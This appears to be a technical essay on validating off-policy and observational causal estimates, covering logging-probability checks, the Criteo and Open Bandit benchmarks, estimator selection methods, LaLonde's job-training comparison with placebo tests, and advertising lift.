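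They tried those intervals on artificial logs with 10 actions and 100,000 records each, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The deployed policy's probabilities were inversely proportional to an action's place in the list, so it chose the first action about 34% of the time and the tenth about 3.4%. On logs with no fault, the uniform candidate produced far fewer false alarms than the "always pick" candidates. This is expected, because ten tests with a 1% error rate each can have a combined error rate of nearly 10%. False alarms from "always pick" became more common with more actions and rarer with more records.

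To simulate missing items, they removed the tenth action from a share of the records. The miss rate was negligible until that share fell to about 10%. At that point, the average number of available actions was 9.9, so the uniform candidate's average weight was 0.99, with a margin of error of about 0.006 for 100,000 records. With 1,000 records, the margin would be ten times as wide, and the test would probably fail to detect that the action was missing from half of them. To simulate a filter, they blocked the first action on some records but logged the original probabilities. Both tests could detect this even when the share of blocked records was small. "Always pick" was more sensitive. The uniform candidate also detected the filter, though it isn't guaranteed to.

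### Earlier tests on search logs

Li, Chen and colleagues had already described three checks and run two of them on data from a search engine's spelling corrector. The most thorough is to log the random seed behind each choice, so that an analyst can replay the draw and see whether it gives the recorded action. The simplest, the arithmetic mean test, compares how often an action appears with how often it should appear given the recorded probabilities.

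The harmonic mean test takes one action and scores each record 1/p if that action appears and 1/(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the action's recorded probability in that situation. If p is correct, the expected score is p · 1/p + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 2. The test requires p even on records where the system chose something else, so the analyst needs the full deployed policy. London and Joachims's test needs only the probability of the action shown, which helps when nobody can recreate the old system. They doubt that the harmonic test has any advantage that makes up for this. The harmonic test also can't detect errors when p is always 1/2, because every record then scores 2 whatever the true probability. The faulty two-article log would therefore pass it but fail the arithmetic test, because the log has 800 football records and its recorded probabilities give an expected 500.

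Li, Chen and colleagues ran the arithmetic and harmonic tests on about 15 million impressions from one week in late 2013 and found no major problems. The tests had exposed faults in earlier rounds of data collection, which the team then fixed. They warn that such tests detect "some but not all data issues". They got better evidence by comparing estimates for a different policy with its live results from the same week. The estimated daily click rates were close to the live ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. An estimate of their main metric that ignored the probabilities was much further off.

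### Criteo's advertising data

In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues released data on more than 100 million ad impressions from Criteo, an advertising company. Each banner showed one to six products, which the deployed policy drew one after another without replacement. The probability of a banner is therefore up to six probabilities multiplied together, and can be very small. Because the pool of products changed from one impression to the next, the team could not use the arithmetic and harmonic tests and checked the average weight instead.

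For the deployed policy it was 1.000 at every banner size, as it had to be. For a uniform candidate it was not:

| Products in banner | Average weight (99% interval) | Largest value of 1/probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 ± 0.012 | 536,000 |
| 2 | 0.931 ± 0.048 | 338 million |
| 3 | 0.860 ± 0.090 | 32 billion |
| 4 | 0.877 ± 0.389 | 9.8 trillion |
| 5 | 0.373 ± 0.115 | 2.0 trillion |
| 6 | 0.506 ± 0.066 | 2,340 trillion |

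The problem was hidden when candidates were close to the deployed policy. With five products, a mixture of 99.9% deployed policy and 0.1% uniform policy averaged 0.999, while an even mixture of the two averaged 0.686.

The average weight can fall short of 1 even when the recorded probabilities are right. Six products from a pool of 60 can fill a banner in about 36 billion ways, but the six-product data represent roughly 130 million impressions, so most of the rare banners whose huge weights should bring the average up to 1 never appeared. This is probably the main cause of the shortfall, but the average alone can't rule out a recording fault.

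Either way, the estimates were unusable. With five products, the uniform candidate was estimated at 59 clicks per 10,000 impressions by plain importance weighting and 157 by the self-normalised version, while the deployed policy got 126. Lefortier and colleagues concluded that the intervals were unreliable in such cases and restricted their benchmark to one-product banners. Even there, the interval of 0.982 ± 0.012 excludes 1, so the data would fail London and Joachims's rule, though a 2% shortfall is far less worrying.

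Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, complain that the average weight comes with no precise guideline for rejecting an estimate. They reject an estimate when its effective sample size is below 1% of the records. That rule guards against thin overlap, but it can't replace the average-weight test. On the faulty two-article log, the candidate that shows the election story 90% of the time has an effective sample size of about 398, higher than the 246 it gets from the correct log. The fault shows up in its average weight, which is 0.52 when it should be close to 1. Even for thin overlap, the usual warning signs are only moderately informative. Across 540 test settings in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), the correlation with the actual error was −0.41 for effective sample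 size and 0.35 for the largest weight.

### Newer systems and checks

Some systems never record a probability, so analysts reconstruct it later. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reconstructed probabilities from a pilot of 23 sessions with a health coach built on a language model. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.05 for the coach's choice of style and 0.157 for its choice of tool. If the true probability is 36% and the reconstruction gives 20%, the weight is 1.8 times too large. Even recorded probabilities may be approximations. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reports that one policy's probabilities in a public dataset from a fashion retailer are estimates from repeated random draws.

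Similar faults occur in language-model training, where one program samples answers from the model and another updates the model using the probability of each token (a word or part of one). Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways these probabilities can be wrong. The sampler may discard unlikely tokens before drawing but report probabilities that don't reflect this, much like the music service with its filter. It may also be running an older copy of the model. Converting text back into tokens can change the sequence, and filtering answers by their score changes which ones remain. Their remedies include reporting the distribution actually used and passing on the original tokens.

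Small numerical differences can matter even when both programs run the same model. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average gap per token was small, but the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7 for a few tokens. In one run with the mismatch, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while a run with identical probabilities reached 0.753. One common measure of the gap is signed, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in the average-weight test.

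Companies check live experiments with a simple test related to the arithmetic mean test. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) describes an alert that fires when the split between two groups differs significantly from the intended one. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) applied such a test on each of nine days and found no mismatch. It also compared the groups on data from before the treatment and found no fault.

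Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, recommends logging the probability that the random-number generator actually used, after any guardrails. The analyst can then group records by that probability and check, for example, that the treatment was given in about 20% of the records where its logged probability is near 20%. This check would catch the error in the two-article log but not the one in the six-record example, because every estimated probability there is 1/2 and each action does appear half the time.

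A balance check would catch that error. For each ad, the analyst weights the ad's impressions by 1/probability and compares the weighted average of a recorded feature with the feature's average over all eligible impressions. In the six-record example, one value of z makes up two thirds of each action's weighted records but only half of all records. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) used this check on advertising logs in which the hour of day was out of balance by more than 0.2 standard deviations for at least one ad before weighting.

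### Faults that pass every test

These tests don't normally use the outcome, so they can't show whether the site recorded the wrong one. If the site counts accidental clicks, or cares about subscriptions but records clicks, the average weight stays the same. The tests can also miss records that disappear because of their outcome. Suppose the two-article site loses the records of half the visits that had no click. It keeps 420 football records and 108 election records, close to the original 80/20 split. The average weight is 0.99 for "always football" and 1.02 for "always election", both well within the range expected by chance, but the click rate in the log has risen from 5.6% to 10.6%. The on-policy check also passes, unless the analyst compares the estimate with a count from outside the log. Criteo deliberately kept only a tenth of its unclicked impressions, but Lefortier and colleagues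 knew the fraction and corrected for it.

Unmeasured confounding is mainly a danger when analysts estimate the probabilities afterwards. If nobody recorded z in the six-record example, no balance check could include it. Saco likewise notes that comparing probabilities with frequencies can expose severe logging errors but can't validate the causal assumptions.

A log from the old policy also cannot show how people will adapt to a new one. Malmir and colleagues assume that a given person's response to a given ad stays the same under the candidate policy. But a policy that favours sensational headlines might attract clicks at first, until visitors learn to ignore them or stop coming. The estimate would then be too high even if the recorded probabilities were perfect. Even the live comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues lasted only a week, which may be too short for such habits to change.

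## Fashion recommendations: predicting a second policy that also ran

A log with correct probabilities can still produce a bad estimate. If a company runs two policies at once, an analyst can test an estimator more directly by predicting one policy's results from the other's records. The Yahoo! and search-engine teams did this with their own data. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Aihara and colleagues, 2020) let anyone do it by releasing more than 26 million records from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion store. Before that, researchers mostly compared estimators in simulators, such as the Caltech suite that Voloshin and colleagues used, or on classification datasets converted into logs.

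For seven days in late November 2019, the store showed visitors three recommended items at a time and chose at random which of two policies would pick them. One policy picked items uniformly at random. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item, given its record so far, and shows the items with the highest draws. It favours popular items but occasionally tries others. The company had trained this adaptive policy for over a month beforehand, so its choices had largely settled. The experiment covered three campaigns:

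| Campaign | Items | Random policy | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 1.37 million records, 0.35% clicked | 12.17 million records, 0.50% clicked |
| Men's | 34 | 0.45 million records, 0.51% clicked | 4.08 million records, 0.67% clicked |
| Women's | 46 | 0.86 million records, 0.48% clicked | 7.77 million records, 0.64% clicked |

### The two-policy test

The test has four steps, which Open Bandit Pipeline's *Evaluation of OPE*, the guide to the accompanying software, also sets out:

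1. Treat policy A as the deployed policy and policy B as the candidate.
2. Estimate B's click rate from A's records alone.
3. Compute B's actual click rate from B's own records.
4. Divide the gap between the two, ignoring its sign, by B's actual click rate.

Saito and colleagues repeated this 30 times for each estimator, redrawing A's records at random with replacement each time, and then swapped the two policies. They also ran a harder version, in which the estimate used only the earlier part of A's log and the actual click rate came from the later part of B's. These are the average errors for the "All" campaign:

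| Estimator | Random → adaptive, same period | Random → adaptive, later period | Adaptive → random, same period | Adaptive → random, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 23.4% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 29.4% |
| Importance weighting | 5.1% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Self-normalised weighting | 5.1% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| Doubly robust | 5.3% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 14.9% |
| Switch, limit 5 | 15.4% | 16.9% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
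| Switch, limit 100 | 5.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The switch estimator is a doubly robust estimator that skips the correction for any record whose weight exceeds a limit and relies on the outcome model for those records. When it uses the adaptive policy's data to predict the random policy's results in the same period, the error is 26.8% with a limit of 5 and 2.1% with a limit of 500.

The direct method did badly throughout. A forecast that simply repeated the random policy's click rate of 0.35% would be 30% too low for the adaptive policy, and the direct method was off by 23%. Repeating the adaptive policy's 0.50% would be 43% too high for the random policy, and the direct method was off by 35%. Its errors probably leaned towards the average of the log it learned from, in which case it captured only about a fifth of the difference between the policies. Saito and colleagues found that its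 outcome model was no real improvement on predicting the average click rate for everyone. The model would still have passed an on-policy check almost by construction, because it was a logistic regression.

More data didn't help the direct method. The adaptive log has about nine times as many records as the random one, but the method's error was about 0.12 percentage points of click rate with either log. Log size may matter more for how the weighted estimators rank. On the smallest log, the random policy's 450,000 records for the men's campaign, self-normalised weighting had an error of 9.3%, the doubly robust estimator 9.7% and plain importance weighting 11.1%. On all three adaptive logs, which have at least four million records each, plain importance weighting beat the other two. This comparison is rough, because the logs also differ in their overlap with the candidate, and the differences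 on the smallest log are well within the random variation of about 4 points. The doubly robust estimator also had fewer records for its estimate, because 30% were used to fit its model.

The same caution applies to other small differences in the table. The random policy's actual click rate has a margin of error of about 3% of its value, so an estimation error of 2.3% is indistinguishable from zero.

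When the test period came later, importance weighting's error rose from 5.1% to 9.2% in one direction and from 2.3% to 8.3% in the other. The switch estimator with a limit of 100 moved into first place for the random policy, with an error of 1.3%, but this was probably luck. In all three campaigns, the direct method's error grew for the adaptive policy, where its estimate was probably too low, and shrank for the random policy, where its estimate was probably too high. A rise in click rates during the week would explain both changes. The switch estimator relies partly on the same kind of model, so its estimate for the random policy was probably also too high until the actual click rate rose to match it. An on-policy check using later records could reveal a general rise in clicks, because the rise would also appear under the deployed policy.

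### From policy B to an untried policy C

The two-policy test is stronger than an on-policy check because it includes the covariance between the weights and the model's error. It also tests importance weighting, because the weights varied widely, whereas in an on-policy check they are all 1. In the random-to-adaptive direction, no weight can have exceeded 50, because the switch estimator with a limit of 50 gave exactly the same results as the doubly robust estimator. In the other direction, some weights exceeded 1,000, because the two estimators differed even with a limit of 1,000. The store assigned policies at random, so both groups had the same mix of visitors on average.

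The test covers only two policies, but the analyst usually wants to know about a third. Suppose a store has three items. Policy A shows each item a third of the time, and policy B shows them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model's predicted click rates are 2 percentage points too low for the first item, 5 points too high for the second and 3 points too low for the third. Its average error is zero under A, since −2 + 5 − 3 = 0, and also under B, since 0.6 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0. The model passes both tests, but its estimate for a policy C that always shows the second item is 5 points too high.

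The Open Bandit results show that an estimator's accuracy for one pair of logging and predicted policies may not carry over to another. In the men's campaign, the doubly robust estimator was slightly better than plain importance weighting at predicting the adaptive policy from the random policy's log. When predicting the random policy from the adaptive policy's log, the doubly robust estimator had an error of 15.0%, compared with 2.9% for importance weighting.

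Neither policy at ZOZOTOWN used information about the visitor. A model could therefore overestimate how often younger visitors click on coats and underestimate how often older visitors do, without affecting either policy's estimate. A policy C that chose items by age would expose those errors. The analysis also assumes that clicks on an item don't depend on the other two items shown with it, which Saito and colleagues acknowledge might not hold.

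### Choosing an estimator with only one policy

Most analysts have no second policy to test against. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, adapted a standard technique from machine learning to choose among estimators using a single log. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a yardstick that is right on average, either importance weighting or the doubly robust estimator, and estimate its variance.
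2. For each estimator on the shortlist, split the log in two at random. Use one part for the estimator and the other for the yardstick, with the noisier of the two getting more records.
3. Estimate the candidate policy's value with the estimator on its part and the yardstick on the other, and square the difference.
4. Repeat for ten random splits, average the squared differences, and add a margin for how much they vary.
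5. Pick the estimator with the lowest total and apply it to the whole log.

This method scores every estimator on the candidate policy itself, which the two-policy test does not. It also avoids training a neural network, which an earlier method, PAS-IF, does to split one log into two, as if two different policies had produced them.

Cief and colleagues tested their cross-validation method on nine classification datasets converted into logs, so they knew the true values. When choosing among importance weighting, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, it avoided the worst option and did better on average than PAS-IF and another existing method. It also worked when its own yardstick was a poor estimator, so it wasn't simply choosing the yardstick. They then used it to tune the settings of seven other estimators across 90 combinations of dataset, deployed policy and candidate policy.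 Settings recommended by theory generally did best where they existed, and cross-validation often matched them. Using 90% of the records for the estimator and 10% for the yardstick made the yardstick too noisy.

An obvious objection is that the yardstick is itself an importance-weighted estimate, so the method can't settle whether importance weighting is trustworthy. The theory from Cief and colleagues makes this explicit. Let V̂ be the estimator's answer on the whole log, V̂ₖ and Ṽₖ the answers of the estimator and the yardstick on split k, and μ̂ and μ̃ their averages over all possible splits. Then

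(V̂ − V)² ≤ 2 E[(V̂ₖ − Ṽₖ)²] + 4 Var(V̂ₖ) + 4 Var(Ṽₖ) + 4 (μ̂ − V̂)² + 4 (μ̃ − V)²

The method measures the first term, but the last term is the yardstick's squared error on this log, which more splits can't reduce. That error shrinks as the log grows if the yardstick is right on average. It may not shrink if the recorded probabilities are wrong or if an unrecorded factor affected both the actions and the outcomes.

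In the faulty two-article log, importance weighting gives 3.7% for the candidate that mostly shows the election story, but a direct method that uses each story's average click rate gives the correct 7.7%. Cross-validation with importance weighting as the benchmark would usually select the wrong estimate. A doubly robust benchmark would work better here, but only because the outcome model happens to be right.

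Cief and colleagues showed that a biased yardstick is a real problem. When they used the direct method as the yardstick, their procedure systematically chose the direct method, even where it performed badly. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, published in August 2026, reported a related effect in data from three randomised trials. In all three, a weighted or doubly robust estimator came first when an importance-weighted yardstick used the same records as the estimators, but the direct method came first when the yardstick used separate records. Cief and colleagues avoid the noise shared through common records by keeping the two parts of each split separate, but both parts still share any faults in the log they come from.

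### Whether effective sample size predicts error

The 2026 benchmark also tested whether an analyst can tell from the log alone which estimates to distrust. It covers policies that treat the highest-scoring share of a population, such as sending a discount to the 20% of a shop's customers most likely to respond. These policies have no randomness, so a record's weight is either zero or 1/d, where d is the deployed policy's probability of the action taken. All the logs were synthetic, and d was never below 2%, so no weight exceeded 50.

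Across different logs, effective sample size was a fairly good guide to whether the importance-weighted estimate was more than 10% off. When a setting with an error that large was compared with a setting without one, the first had the smaller effective sample size, as a share of its records, about 85% of the time. Both effective sample size and accuracy depended heavily on how closely the deployed policy agreed with the candidate. Among logs from the most decisive deployed policies, the median effective sample size was 56% of the records when the deployed policy used the candidate's own scores and 19% when its scores were unrelated to the candidate's. The share of estimates more than 10% off was 8% in the first case and 32% in the second.

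Within a single log, effective sample size was a poor guide to error. The benchmark ranked 12 candidate policies on each of 450 logs, and the median correlation between effective sample size and error was only −0.11. The correlation had the expected sign in 58% of the logs, not much more than the 50% that chance would give. The measure can therefore help a company choose which log to rely on, but it is little help in identifying the candidates that a given log can evaluate well.

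No single cut-off for effective sample size worked everywhere either. The benchmark's warning rule used 36% of the records, together with a measure of missing support, while Zenati and colleagues used 1%. In one set of new tests, 52% of the estimates that the rule flagged were more than 10% off, compared with 7% of the rest. In another set, where the logs were much larger, no estimate was more than 10% off, whatever its effective sample size.

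Effective sample size also depends on good probabilities. When the benchmark replaced the exact probabilities with estimates, the share of importance-weighted estimates more than 10% off rose from about 6% to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimator barely changed. Effective sample size remained a useful warning with a flexible model of the probabilities. With the crudest model, which gave everyone the same probability of treatment, it was misleading, and the bad setting had the smaller value only 5% of the time. If every estimated probability is about the same, the weights hardly vary, and the effective sample size mostly reflects how often the logged actions match the candidate policy's choices. They matched most often where the true probabilities were most extreme, which is also where treating the probabilities as equal causes the most error.

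### Learning a policy from the log that scores it

So far the candidate has come from somewhere other than the log. Often, though, an analyst learns the policy from the same records that they then use to score it. Some people in the log did unusually well by chance, and the learned policy tends to repeat whatever happened to them. Its estimated value then includes some of their luck. (Picking the best of many candidates causes a similar problem, which comes up again with trading rules.)

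In the benchmark's eight settings where the true effects were known, the doubly robust estimate was always too high, by 6% to 39%. An on-policy check would not reveal this error, because nobody chose the deployed policy using these records.

A common remedy is to fit the outcome model on separate records, which is good practice for a policy fixed in advance. Here it increased the bias by 16% to 36%. A model fitted to the same records partly fits their random variation, so its predictions are closer to the outcomes. When the model is fitted to separate records, outcomes that were high by chance exceed its predictions by more, and the doubly robust correction adds that excess to the estimate.

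Splitting the records for learning the policy as well worked much better. The analyst learns a policy on one part of the data, scores it on another, and then rotates the parts. This cut the bias by 58% to 92%. However, it estimates how well the learning procedure does on average, and the company deploys a policy learned from all the records, which may do somewhat better or worse. Seven of the eight settings used the same group of people with different simulated outcomes, so the percentages may not carry over to other populations. The three randomised trials in the benchmark showed no upward bias in the first place.

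### Decisions with many steps

Choosing an estimator is harder when each action affects later situations. Many methods for such problems fit a function Q(s, a), the expected total of future outcomes after taking action a in state s and following the candidate policy from then on. An analyst may have dozens of versions of Q, fitted with different settings, and no recorded value of Q to compare them with. What the log does contain is individual steps, and the true Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

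Q(s, a) = E[y + γ Q(s′, c) | s, a]

where s′ is the next state, Q(s′, c) is the average of Q over the candidate's actions there, and γ discounts later outcomes. It is tempting to pick the version with the smallest average of (Q(s, a) − y − γ Q(s′, c))² on held-out steps. But this can favour a wrong answer, as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain. The squared error includes the random variation in what happens next, and a version of Q that understates the differences between next states makes that variation look smaller.

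Suppose a process starts in one state and moves with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which gives 0, and then ends. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 for the start, 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one. Their squared error is always 0.25 at the first step and zero at the second, for an average of 0.125. Incorrect values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 have a squared error of 0.0625 at both steps, so they appear better than the true values, with half the average error.

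Van der Laan and colleagues avoid this by averaging before taking the size of the error, so that random variation cancels out. They compare each version i with every other version j, using the difference hᵢⱼ = Qᵢ − Qⱼ to decide which steps count most. Version i's score is its worst result:

maxⱼ { |avg hᵢⱼ(s, a) · (Qᵢ(s, a) − y − γ Qᵢ(s′, c))| − ¼ |avg hᵢⱼ(s, a) · (hᵢⱼ(s, a) − γ hᵢⱼ(s′, c))| }

The method selects the version with the lowest score. If version j is the true Q, then hᵢⱼ is exactly version i's error, and the comparison concentrates on the states where i is wrong. The second term limits how much comparisons with very bad versions can distort the score. In the example, the true version scores 0 and the wrong one about 0.023, so the method selects the true one.

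On 60 test problems with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the versions this tournament chose had an average error of 1.78 in the policy's value, compared with 2.46 for the better form of an earlier tournament and 6.75 for the squared-error rule. On 220 problems based on Deep OPE, an older benchmark from 2021, the two tournaments were nearly tied, with average errors of about 0.6 of the whole range of policy values in each environment. Errors that large make most policies impossible to tell apart, and choosing well among 60 fitted versions helps little if none of them is accurate.

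The tournament's guarantee also requires that a version's errors show up strongly enough in the logged steps. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this holds automatically if the data come from the candidate policy in a steady state, but it can fail if they come from another policy. A second form of the tournament removes the requirement by weighting each step by how much more often the candidate would reach it. It did better when the researchers made sure that about a tenth of the logged runs followed the candidate, and worse on the 60 Hopper problems, with an average error of 2.31. The weights are also estimates, and making them more accurate didn't consistently improve the estimates of policy value.

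## Job training and advertising: observational estimates against randomised trials

ZOZOTOWN assigned visitors to policies at random, but people usually join a training programme or see an advert for reasons that also affect what they earn or buy. Estimates from ordinary records may therefore suffer from confounding that can't be detected from the records themselves. Economists can measure the resulting bias by replacing the control group of a randomised experiment with people from ordinary records, then checking whether statistical adjustment recovers the experiment's original estimate.

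*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) compares observational estimates with a randomised trial of the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US jobs programme of the mid-1970s. The programme served women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. It randomly assigned qualified applicants either to a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, with counselling, or to a control group that received no help from the programme. Afterwards, women in the programme earned $851 a year more than women in the control group, and men earned $886 more (in 1982 dollars). The men's estimate has a standard error of $476, so the experimental benchmark is itself imprecise.

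LaLonde then replaced the controls with people from two national surveys. The men in the programme had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. A plain comparison with the higher-earning group suggests that training cut men's earnings by $15,578. LaLonde also picked out smaller groups that looked more like the trainees, such as men who weren't working when the survey reached them, and tried a range of standard regressions on each.

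With the fullest adjustment available for every group, the estimated effect ran from −$1,228 to $1,466 for men and from −$99 to $2,919 for women. LaLonde also tried James Heckman's two-step method, which models who joins the programme and uses the result to correct for hidden differences in earning power. It gave narrower but still wide ranges, from −$1,333 to $213 for men and from $439 to $1,747 for women. Without the experiment, a researcher would have had little basis for choosing among these figures.

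An on-policy check would not have exposed the errors in LaLonde's regressions. The candidate policy is to train nobody, and the data don't include what the trainees would have earned without the programme. Like the outcome models described earlier, the regressions match each group's average earnings by construction, so they pass the check even when they get the sign of the programme's effect wrong.

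### Matching on the propensity score

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba went back to the men's data and got much better results. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, 185 trainees and 260 controls, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe the approach, which relies on the propensity score, the probability that a person with given recorded characteristics is a trainee. In outline:

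1. Pool the trainees with the survey members and fit a model of who is a trainee.
2. Drop survey members whose score is below the lowest score of any trainee.
3. Match each trainee with survey members who have similar scores, or sort everyone into bands of similar scores.
4. Compare earnings within the matches or bands, and average the differences over the trainees.

The analyst can match on the score instead of on ten characteristics at once. If trainees and survey members with the same recorded characteristics would have earned the same on average without training, then so would trainees and survey members with the same score. Dehejia and Wahba's estimates came close to the experimental figure, which they attributed to discarding the survey members who were nothing like the trainees.

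Smith and Todd, in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that the matching estimates were highly sensitive to both the variables in the propensity score and the sample. Dehejia (2005) replied in *Practical propensity score matching* that each pairing of trainees with a comparison group needs its own model of the score, and that researchers should always check whether small changes to that model move the estimate. This is good advice, but the sample does seem to matter a great deal. Dehejia and Wahba's men made up only 62% of LaLonde's trainees, and they had been poorer and more often out of work than the rest. On LaLonde's full male sample, Imbens and Xu found that most modern estimators give a negative effect, although the experimental estimate was $886.

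Estimates can be stable across methods and still be wrong, even after overlap is improved. Imbens and Xu ran ten estimators on Dehejia and Wahba's trainees, with each survey in turn as the comparison group. The plain difference in average earnings put the effect at −$8,497 with the Current Population Survey and −$15,204 with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. The other nine estimators adjusted for recorded characteristics. With the Current Population Survey, all nine found a positive effect, and several came near the experimental figure of $1,794. When Imbens and Xu trimmed the sample to people with good overlap, the estimates clustered around the trimmed sample's own experimental figure of $1,911. With the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the nine adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. Trimming brought them closer together but made them all negative, while the matching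 experimental figure was $306, though the standard errors are too large to rule out chance.

The comparison with the Current Population Survey produced an average effect close to the experimental one, but it had large errors for particular kinds of trainee. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of training for people with each trainee's characteristics. These estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the survey comparison, where more than a quarter were below zero. A candidate policy that used the survey estimates to train only people with a positive predicted effect would have turned away over a quarter of the trainees. After trimming, the two sets of estimates roughly agreed, though the survey's range was still wider.

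### Asking for an effect known to be zero

A placebo test uses the method to estimate an effect whose true size is already known, usually zero. The training took place after 1975, so it can't have changed what people earned in 1975. If the method estimates a nonzero effect on 1975 earnings, the trainees must have differed from the comparison group in some way that the adjustment didn't account for. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control. The analyst can also keep the real outcome and replace the treatment with one that should have no effect, for example by comparing two groups that both received no training.

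Placebo tests can catch confounding, which an on-policy check can't. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with mild or severe illness, suppose the hospital had also recorded how many days each patient spent in bed before seeing a doctor. The treated patients would have spent fewer days in bed, and the treatment couldn't have caused that difference because it came afterwards.

LaLonde ran this test, though the name came later. The figures below come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and are all adjusted for age, schooling and race:

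| Comparison group | Apparent effect on 1975 earnings (truth: 0) | Estimated effect on later earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Women: experimental controls | −$22 | $861 |
| Women heading households | −$4,882 | −$2,143 |
| Those on welfare in 1975 | −$1,515 | $870 |
| Those on welfare and not working in 1976 | −$100 | $2,915 |
| Men: experimental controls | −$21 | $798 |
| Men heading households | −$7,624 | −$8,067 |
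| Those not working in spring 1976 | −$3,669 | −$3,482 |
| Those not working in spring 1975 or 1976 | $455 | −$509 |

The comparison group of women on welfare in 1975 gives an estimate within $19 of the simple experimental figure, but it fails the placebo test badly. LaLonde remarks that few econometricians would have reported that estimate. The subgroup who were also out of work in 1976 passes the test easily, but its estimate is about $2,100 too high.

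The women who passed were a poor match for the experimental controls, as their later earnings show. In 1975 they earned $937 on average and the controls earned $877, but by 1979 they earned $1,602 and the controls $3,819, although neither group had received the training. Women who apply for a jobs programme are probably more ready to work than other women on welfare. That would have had little effect on earnings in 1975, when hardly anyone in either group was earning much, but a large effect four years later.

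A little algebra shows what a pass requires. Suppose one hidden factor affects earnings, and let Δ be the average difference in that factor between trainees and comparison people with the same recorded characteristics. Let g₁ be the factor's effect on 1975 earnings, g₂ its effect on later earnings, and τ the true effect of training. Then, on average,

estimated effect on 1975 earnings = g₁ · Δ

estimated effect on later earnings = τ + g₂ · Δ

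A pass shows that g₁ · Δ is near zero. The analyst can infer that g₂ · Δ is also near zero only if the hidden factor affects 1975 earnings enough that g₁ isn't itself near zero. If there are several hidden factors, the analyst must also rule out that their effects cancel in 1975 but not later. The 1975 data can't establish these conditions, so the analyst has to rely on knowledge of how people got into the programme and what drives their earnings.

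When the test fails, subtracting the false effect on 1975 earnings from the estimate may not correct it. This subtraction is roughly what economists call difference in differences, and it needs the stronger assumption that g₁ equals g₂. For the women, it gave estimates between $2,126 and $3,578 across eight comparison groups, all far above the trial's $851. People often enter training after an unusually bad year, so their earnings would have recovered somewhat anyway.

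LaLonde had 14 comparison groups across both surveys, eight for women and six for men. With the adjustment used in the table, only two passed the placebo test at the 5% level, and a third narrowly failed. The estimates from the two that passed were about $2,100 too high and $1,400 too low. The two most accurate estimates, $870 and $756 for women, came from groups that failed. The 14 groups overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 14 separate tests would. The men's group that passed did so only weakly, because the test's margin of error was about $1,400 either way, more than the whole effect of the programme.

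Failing the check was more informative than passing it. The six worst estimates, each off by about $3,000 or more, all came with a false effect of over $3,600 on 1975 earnings.

Imbens and Xu repeated the test with their ten estimators, this time adjusting for 1974 earnings too. The experimental controls passed, but with either survey, every estimator gave a large negative effect on 1975 earnings, even after trimming. They think the earlier success with the Current Population Survey may have given researchers false confidence. A failure is somewhat ambiguous, though, because the placebo test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, while the main analysis includes them, and adjusting for them may be what removes the bias. For the women in LaLonde's study, many modern estimates were close to the experimental figure, but a placebo test on the number of children in 1975 failed.

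Imbens and Xu have one dataset that passes the check convincingly, a survey of Massachusetts lottery players from the 1980s. It records six years of earnings before the win, which provides many chances to detect hidden differences. But there is no separate experiment to confirm the estimated effect of winning on later earnings.

### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde had a few hundred trainees and a handful of variables, so modern datasets might do better. Facebook's advertising experiments are large enough for a demanding test of this. Facebook randomly assigns the users an advertiser wants to reach to a test group or a control group, and never shows the campaign to the control group. Some users in the test group don't see it either, because they don't log in or because other advertisers win the auctions for ad space.

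Suppose half of the test group sees the ad. Of those who see it, 1.4% buy the product, compared with 0.8% of those who don't. In the control group, 1.0% buy. The campaign raised purchases across the test group from 1.0% to 1.1%, and since only half of the group saw the ad, that is an increase of 0.2 percentage points among them. Without the ad, 1.2% of them would have bought, so the lift (the increase as a percentage of what would have happened anyway) is 17%. An advertiser with no control group would compare 1.4% with 0.8% and estimate a lift of 75%.

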